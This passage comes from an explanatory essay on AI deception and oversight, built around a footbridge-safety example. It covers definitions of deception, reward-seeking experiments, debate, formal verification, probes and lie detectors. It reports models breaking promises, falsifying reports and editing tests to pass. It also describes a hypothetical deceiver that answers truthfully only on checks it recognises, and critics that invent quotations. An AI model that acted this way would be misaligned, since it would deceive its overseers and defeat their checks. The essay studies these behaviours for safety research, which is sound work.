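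They illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker attacks only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender earns 2 points by standing its ground and 1 by retreating. If the attacker were certain to stay away, a weak defender would retreat and earn 3 points. It bluffs only to influence the attacker's decision, so the bluff is intentional.

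To apply the same test to the footbridge, suppose the county engineer would give approval whatever the system answered. The system that favours construction would no longer have a reason to answer "yes", so its answer counts as deception. The approval-trained network would still write the same reassuring report, so its report does not count as deception. But if the reviewers had approved every report during training, training would not have favoured reassuring ones. The training process and the network together therefore come much closer to meeting the definition of deception than the finished network does alone.

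Imitation is harder to classify. A dishonest seller whose contract was already safe would have less reason to hide the weak joint, and a system that predicts sellers well would have learned this. Adding to the prompt that nobody could cancel the contract might therefore make the predicted brochure more candid. Because the definition is based only on behaviour, it can't be used to distinguish the system's own aims from those of a character it is playing.

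Park and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2023, which Lang and colleagues used in their theorem about partly informed overseers. Under this definition, a system is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. The approval-trained system now qualifies if a high rating counts as an outcome it pursues. A single lie by the system that favours construction might not qualify, because it isn't systematic.

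Frankfurt's concept of "bullshit", meaning claims made without regard for whether they are true, separates the cases differently. A network that writes "safe" for every bridge with correct load calculations is bullshitting, as the shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* seemed to be. The system that favours construction is lying if it has registered the fatigue problem. If it never checked the joint and answered "yes" only to get the bridge built, it would be bullshitting. That answer would still be deception under the intention-based definition, which requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim.

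| Source of the "yes" | Intentional deception? | Systematic false beliefs for another outcome? | Indifference to truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rewarded reassuring reports | Not by the finished network alone | Yes | Yes |
| The system imitates a dishonest seller | Possibly, if the imitation is good | Arguably, in sales contexts | Not in the character it plays |
| The system favours construction and knows of the fault | Yes | Yes, if it happens repeatedly | No |

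Another approach, in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), is to treat a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's internal representations. On this account, if the predictor represents the fault, the imitated brochure is a lie even if the predictor has no aim of its own, but the reassuring report is not a lie if the network never computed the fatigue life.

Lies in this sense do not seem to share one easily recognisable internal pattern. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. In one test, the model was told to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. In another, it denied knowing a user's gender after being told to keep it secret. A probe that read the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception averaged 0.41 across the tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.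 When the researchers trained this kind of probe separately on each kind of lie, it averaged 0.93. The activations usually contained enough information to detect a lie, but a probe trained on one kind did not reliably detect another.

### What an aim adds

A deliberate deceiver has an aim beyond the answer, such as getting the bridge built. To pursue this aim well, it needs to predict which answers the overseer will accept. It can behave differently when it expects someone to check, and it can coordinate its answers so that today's report on a weld fits next month's maintenance schedule.

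The aim is the only one of these features that a system without goals is certain to lack. An evaluation simulator has a detailed model of its overseer. A base model may write more carefully when the prompt resembles an examination, because people write more carefully in examinations. A predictor with one false belief about welds may give thousands of wrong answers that all err in the same direction. But such systems have no reason to use these features together to bring about a particular result.

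This makes spot checks much more informative. Suppose a system wrongly calls 2% of bridges safe, and the county asks specialists to check 100 of its answers, chosen at random. If the errors are unrelated to the checks, there is an 87% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose the system is a deceiver that recognises 95% of the checks and answers those truthfully. Its error rate on the checked answers falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finding an error falls to about 10%. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other bridge examples below.)

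Undirected errors also aren't concentrated on the most important decisions. Imagine 10,000 answers, ten of which concern bridges that carry most of a county's traffic. A system that errs at random 1% of the time gives about 100 wrong answers, but on average only 0.1 of them concern the bridges. A deceiver could answer all ten of those questions wrongly and everything else correctly. Its error rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the random system's, so it would score better on an ordinary accuracy test.

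Repairs are also more likely to last. Retraining with fatigue specialists on the review panel should correct the approval-trained system. A system that favoured construction might instead switch to a fault that the specialists also missed.

All these benefits depend on someone who can recognise a wrong answer. Approval training concentrates errors where its reviewers can't see them, so if the same reviewers do the spot checks, they may miss the errors even though no system is trying to evade detection.

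### Does the reason matter to someone who is harmed?

If a system calls a footbridge safe and a joint then fails, a person standing on the bridge is in the same danger whatever caused the wrong answer, and whether or not that answer counts as deception.

The undirected system can do more harm. In the example with 10,000 answers, it made about 100 errors and the deceiver made ten. If every bridge mattered equally, the county would have been better off with the deceiver, at least while its aim led to only ten lies. Undirected errors are preferable when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, or when test results decide whether people trust the system with more. They are also easier to correct over a long series of questions, but an overseer who asks one question and acts irreversibly on the answer gets little of this benefit.

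### Can training for good grades create an aim?

These advantages last only as long as the system has no aims of its own, and approval training may give it some. A system can earn high grades without representing a grader, as in the earlier worked example of polished errors. But it may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a system that does what its developers intend.

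The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They started with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each comparison, they generated thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

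The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, though this would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests. One model chose the users' preferred style because it predicted that graders would reward it. The researchers also had to give two authorities conflicting preferences, because in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that other authorities shared it.

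The measurement compares how often the two copies use a given style. If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader prefers that style, and $R_2$ is the rate when the rival authority prefers it, the gap is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A gap of zero means that neither authority has more influence, and a positive gap means that the grader has more. For example, rates of 60% and 40% give a gap of about 0.81. The researchers tested the method on three models they had each trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

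They then studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. To cover three coding styles and every pairing of authorities, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, which they tested on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever authority it was paired with. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

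The rise was especially clear on short Python problems that the model answered in a single turn, so restricting a system to answering questions does not prevent its grader's preferences from gaining influence. Quotation marks are harmless, but the researchers also tested whether the same influence affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then break that promise to complete its work.

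The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents had not taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly stop. The same pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

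This comes close to behaviour that depends on being watched. A model that keeps its promises because it thinks honesty earns a good grade may stop when it thinks nobody is grading. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

Reward-seeking need not include every feature of deliberate deception. A system that cares only about the grade on its current answer has no reason to keep that answer consistent with later ones. But a system might instead seek good grades to avoid modification and preserve some other objective, which would give it a reason to coordinate its answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these motives.

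Training that rewards cheating seems to make reward-seeking stronger. The researchers tested two models that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On the short Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

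### Does reinforcement learning always lead to reward-seeking?

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt done for a training course, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may have failed to influence the model's behaviour, which the original researchers had warned could happen with any new model.

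In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied training favours reward-seeking, which suggests one reason why training runs might differ. Practice at working out what a grader will reward can help on many tasks, while a trick that works on one task may be useless on the next. The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the skills it competes with.

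The model's assumptions are deliberately simple, and researchers have only begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' attempts to score well by unintended means as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a motive to perform well in training and evaluations.

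None of this evidence concerns a system trained only to predict. Consequence-invariant training would give Scientist AI's predictor no reward for pleasing an overseer. Even if the predictor took its training penalty into account, predicting accurately would be the best way to reduce it.

Sahbane and colleagues tested a simple version of this remedy in their games. In the war game, they removed the defender's influence on the attacker's decision during training, and the defender learned to behave honestly. But they designed another game in which one player knows a number and can earn points only by influencing another player's guess. When they removed that influence, the player who knew the number learned nothing. A different method, which checked each new strategy and rejected deceptive ones, kept this player both honest and useful. However, it checked every possible situation, which is feasible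 only in very small games.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid the same loss of usefulness by having the model learn from recorded data instead of a listener's reactions. The evidence from o3 is therefore a strong warning about ordinary chatbots but much weaker evidence about this kind of predictor. It would be more relevant if developers started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

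### Could a predictor develop its own aims?

A predictor may need to represent goals even if it has none. To predict a chess champion's next move, part of a network might have to search for moves that help the champion win. This is harmless as long as the network uses the search only to predict the champion.

A more worrying possibility is a network that has an aim of its own and predicts accurately to keep training from changing it. Its answers on the training data could match those of an ordinary predictor, in which case both would receive the same training penalty, as an honest system and an evaluation simulator did.

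The main argument against a hidden aim is that it would require extra computation. The network would have to calculate the correct prediction and also decide whether giving it served the aim. In pure prediction, this second step does not improve the score, whereas in reinforcement learning, planning towards an aim can earn more reward. A predictor without an aim also seems simpler. LawZero adds that seriously harmful predictors would need rare combinations of errors. These arguments make a hidden aim less likely, but a predictor with one could score as well as a predictor without, so scores alone cannot rule it out. A network that already models other agents' aims might also need only a small change to acquire its own.

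### Deception without a drive to deceive

Some alignment researchers argue that a system could deceive its overseers without having a drive to deceive, so looking for such a drive is not enough. Misleading an overseer sometimes really would help to complete a task. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts may discover this by combining ordinary problem-solving methods that are not deceptive in themselves. Training it to avoid thoughts about deception may not help, because it could reach the same plan to mislead while thinking about something else.

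Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the fastest way to get the footbridge approved. According to past records, inspectors take 40 days to approve a complete set of drawings but only nine days when the same drawings arrive in eight separate parts. The tool treats this as a pattern in processing times and recommends eight parts. But the complete set takes longer because inspectors compare the drawings with one another. When the drawings arrive separately, nobody checks the weld against the expected number of footsteps, and the inspectors approve a bridge they would otherwise have rejected.

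The tool did not need to represent the inspectors or what they would believe. But the intention-based definition could still count this as deception, because the tool would have had no reason to prefer eight parts if quick approval were guaranteed. Its aim came from the user's request. Training against deceptive thoughts would have had little to penalize, since the system did not represent any part of its plan as deceptive.

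Developers could prevent deliberate deception in two broad ways. They could try to ensure that the system never discovers how deception would help, but this is difficult without also weakening its general problem-solving. Or they could build a system for which deception does not help. Designs without goals take the second approach, which works well for questions such as whether the joint will crack, but less well for requests for plans, because the system then has to search for whatever achieves the user's aim.

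### How honest forecasts can produce a deceptive agent

A system that never makes plans can become part of a larger one that does. This can happen through scaffolding, the software around a model that determines what to ask it and what to do with the answers. Suppose a short program drafts two letters to a bridge inspector, only one of which discloses a weak joint. It asks a predictor how likely the inspector is to approve the bridge after reading each letter. The predictor gives 55% for the candid letter and 90% for the other. The program sends the letter with the higher probability, which omits the weak joint.

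The combined system deceives deliberately, even if both probabilities are accurate and the predictor has no preference about the outcome. It chooses the misleading letter because of the letter's effect on the inspector. If approval were certain whichever letter it sent, the program would not favor the misleading one.

The usual reply is that people can audit scaffolding separately from the model. In this example, the aim appears in a line of readable code that selects the letter most likely to win approval. It would be far harder to find such an aim in a network's billions of weights. To prevent the deception, the auditors could also require the program to use the predictor to estimate how likely each letter is to leave the inspector with a false belief about the joint's safety. If the estimates are 5% for the candid letter and 85% for the other, a limit of 10% allows only the candid one.

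This is an advantage of keeping the predictor separate, but it depends on the scaffolding staying simple and its aims visible. If a language model trained by reinforcement learning writes the letters, it may bring its own aims into the system. If developers train the whole system on how many bridges win approval, the aim may end up encoded in its weights instead of in readable code. Someone else with access to the predictor could also leave out the second question.

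### Why people keep adding agency

People have strong reasons to build such agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete systems that leave every action to people. If a person needs one minute to approve each step of a 5,000-step project, approval alone takes more than 80 hours. A company that lets its system act without waiting for approval can finish sooner, which will put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

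Branwen also argues that agency makes a system better at answering questions. Unlike a system that has to work from a fixed set of information, an agent can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run, when to consult a database and when to stop. Even developers who only want accurate answers therefore have a reason to add some agency.

The spread of commercial AI agents fits Branwen's forecast, but it doesn't show that every predictor will become an agent. A company could sell a fast agent with a separate guardrail that has no goals, and customers worried about the agent's behaviour would have a reason to pay for both. The guardrail would still be under pressure to give better answers. For example, a guardrail that could order a fatigue test on the footbridge's weld would make fewer mistakes than one that had to rely on existing reports.

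If developers then trained the predictor by rewarding it for ordering useful tests, it would learn to choose actions for their effects. They could avoid this by having an engineer or a fixed rule decide which tests to order and showing the predictor only the results. The guardrail would probably be slower and miss some faults that a more active system would find, so the developers would have to accept a commercial disadvantage to keep it free of goals.

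## What protects an overseer when the system answering has no goals?

Even if a developer keeps a guardrail free of goals, approval training and imitation can still lead it to give wrong answers. In both cases, somebody accepts an answer they could not check properly, so an obvious remedy is to help them check it.

### Two advisers instead of one

A program can provide some of this help by checking that every quotation in an answer appears in the source, which prevents a model from inventing evidence. But a model can still mislead with genuine quotations. For example, the county engineer might read a dozen accurate passages about the footbridge's load calculations and none about fatigue.

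In a debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Each system is expected to point out what the other omits. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy has the same structure as everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

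Much of debate's early advantage seems to have come from access to information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that the clearest gains, including those of Khan and colleagues (2024), came from reading tasks in which the debaters could quote a passage the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. The importance of access also fits the reruns of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which accuracy rose without any debate once both models had the missing story.

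Two newer studies tested people on questions they were likely to get wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They arranged their groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. They also gave the same debates to AI judges.

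| Judge and questions | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, science and technology | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85% | 79% |
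| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | One adviser | 84% | 77% |

In both studies, people improved with debate but not with a single adviser. Still, an overseer who is 58% accurate on questions with two options is wrong about two times in five. Pooling people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

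The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance can't easily explain. This is a practical problem because developers would like to use AI judges in training runs, where people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from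 wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two combinations where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique may be enough.

In the footbridge example, either condition could fail. If the critic has learned from the same consultants' reports as the system that wrote the answer, it may also overlook fatigue. If it does raise fatigue, it helps most when the engineer can check its claim. She can confirm for herself that a report contains no fatigue calculation for the welded joint. But if the critic says that the calculation is there and underestimates the stress, she can't easily check, and has to decide whether to believe the critic or the system that wrote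 the answer.

### Training on debates

Developers can also use debates to produce the reward during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts for the solution. In the debate version, another copy of the model first wrote a critique, and that copy was rewarded with the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

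In the ordinary version, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model began adding comments written to look like the judge's, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

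In the earlier worked example, correct answers took over once overseers approved them at a higher rate than polished errors. A good critic could bring that about by talking overseers out of approving the errors. But if critics talked overseers out of approving correct answers just as often, both approval rates would fall and the errors would still take over.

When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode the instruction. The researchers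 think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Debate training protects the overseer by rewarding persuasion on both sides, which is a problem for anyone trying to build a system without goals. It has worked in a subject where a judge can follow a specific objection, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it may work less well where correctness is ambiguous.

### Answers that need no persuasion

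Persuasion stops mattering when an answer comes with a proof that a machine can check. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writing the proof hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Almost no errors are then approved, however polished they are.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers usually test such libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, but this can't rule out crashes on untested inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report,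 the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the tested program crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Nobody could read all 180 million lines, but the overseer only has to read the statements and decide whether they are the right ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements are that each of 239 test programs, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

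A program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a library that converts tonnes to kilonewtons could use the wrong factor and spoil a footbridge's load calculations without ever crashing.

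The risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. If $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=9\times5=45$, but the testers deliberately supplied the false claim that the result is 51. The translator added the assumption that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the translated claim has a valid proof that the checker would be right to accept.

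Both approval training and imitation can produce a wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug. Their example of imitation involves Etcd, a database that uses a well-known method called Raft to keep its copies consistent. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd's version of Raft, it essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

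Developers can reduce this risk by taking the statement from somewhere other than the model and translating the program mechanically. Anthropic's project did something similar. Its statements came from existing tests, and its proofs were about the compiled code itself. This approach isn't possible for most of what the county engineer wants to know. A proof could show that the joint will last forty years if a certain fatigue formula holds and a certain number of people cross each day, but someone would still have to judge whether those assumptions fit the bridge.

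### Describing a better evaluator

When answers can't be checked mechanically, developers have to train on ratings that sometimes reward the wrong thing. In evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in 2026, each training example includes a description of its evaluator, so the model can learn how the description affects which answers are rewarded. When people use the model, developers replace that description with one of a better evaluator than any in training.

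Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on slanted answers to political questions, each labelled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. They then gave it a label it had never seen, "unbiased". An automated grader scored its even-handedness at 64.8%, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost. Closely related models wrote the training answers and graded the results, which may have favoured the method.

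In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem and the model said whether it was right. Calling a wrong answer wrong always earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was labeled. When the evaluator was labeled not suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages include the three of nine training runs in which the method failed.

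The arithmetic task is easier than the real problem because its training included evaluators who rewarded honesty. Whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, telling the truth earned more, so the final label only extended a pattern the model had already seen. None of the footbridge reviewers could check fatigue, so their ratings contain no such pattern. A model given the label "this reviewer can test for fatigue" would have to infer that it should now report what it knows about the joint. It might instead add a few cautious paragraphs of the kind that strict reviewers seem to like. Both responses fit the training data, and the theorems about honest answers rely on the same ambiguity.

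### Reading the answer inside the network

Another way to avoid relying on the ratings is to ignore the system's answer and read its internal states. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on 96 models trained for the study to answer in two ways. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made a consistent, fairly plausible mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only when its first digit was one too high.

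The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could have learned to read either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts. The best type recovered 89% of the difference between Bob's mistakes and the truth, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those used in training. A separate detector, trained without any examples of wrong answers, usually flagged Bob's answers as different, scoring 0.95 where guessing gives 0.5.

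These results are encouraging, but the models certainly knew the correct answers, because the researchers had trained them to give those answers as Alice. The models also made the mistakes only when the prompt contained a particular name.

Lie detectors look for signs of lying rather than for the correct answer. In their July 2026 study, Moustafa and colleagues trained such detectors on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together. No single kind of lie produced the best detector for every test, and training on all three together never produced the best one. One test used models that falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. Detectors trained on other lies mostly scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this test, far below guessing, because they consistently rated the denials as more honest than the truthful replies.

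Every lie in Moustafa and colleagues' tests contradicted something the model believed, so the tests don't show whether a lie detector would notice an error with no intention behind it. In the footbridge case, that depends on what the network has worked out. Approval training might leave a network that calculates the fatigue life but routinely omits it from the report. A probe for the correct answer could then reveal the fault, even if nothing in the network looked like lying. If reviewers never rewarded the calculation, the network may not perform it, and there would be nothing for either the lie detector or the correct-answer probe to find. And if the network has learned from its training text that such joints never crack, even a probe that works perfectly will indicate that the joint is sound.

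A probe can still help if it makes different mistakes from people. In an invented example, if reviewers miss 20% of faults and a probe independently misses 20%, both miss only 4%. But developers would have to keep the probe out of training, because rewarding answers that satisfy it would select for whatever gets past it, as happened with the reviewers.

### When a system should decline to answer

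If none of these methods makes an answer reliable, the system can state how uncertain it is or decline to answer. Scientist AI's guardrail includes a version of this. How confident the system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a correct answer of "safe" brings the county 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one does 9 units of harm. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worthwhile on average only if $p>9(1-p)$, so $p$ must be above 90%.

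The rule works only if the probability is accurate, and both routes to a wrong answer can distort it. The footbridge reviewers gave lower marks to reports that expressed doubt, so training on their ratings would teach a system to sound sure. A text predictor that writes "we are confident" is imitating confident consultants. A separate forecast scored on accuracy would be more trustworthy once enough similar bridges had aged to test it.

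Declining also removes many correct answers. Carro and colleagues measured this for their human judges, but not for AI systems. Across all judgments made after a debate, 61.3% were correct. Keeping only those with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the judgments. Out of 1,000 judgments, this filter would remove about 318 wrong ones and 406 correct ones. At the same rates, a county with 40 bridges to assess would get 11 answers, about three of them wrong, and would have to pay specialists to examine the other 29.
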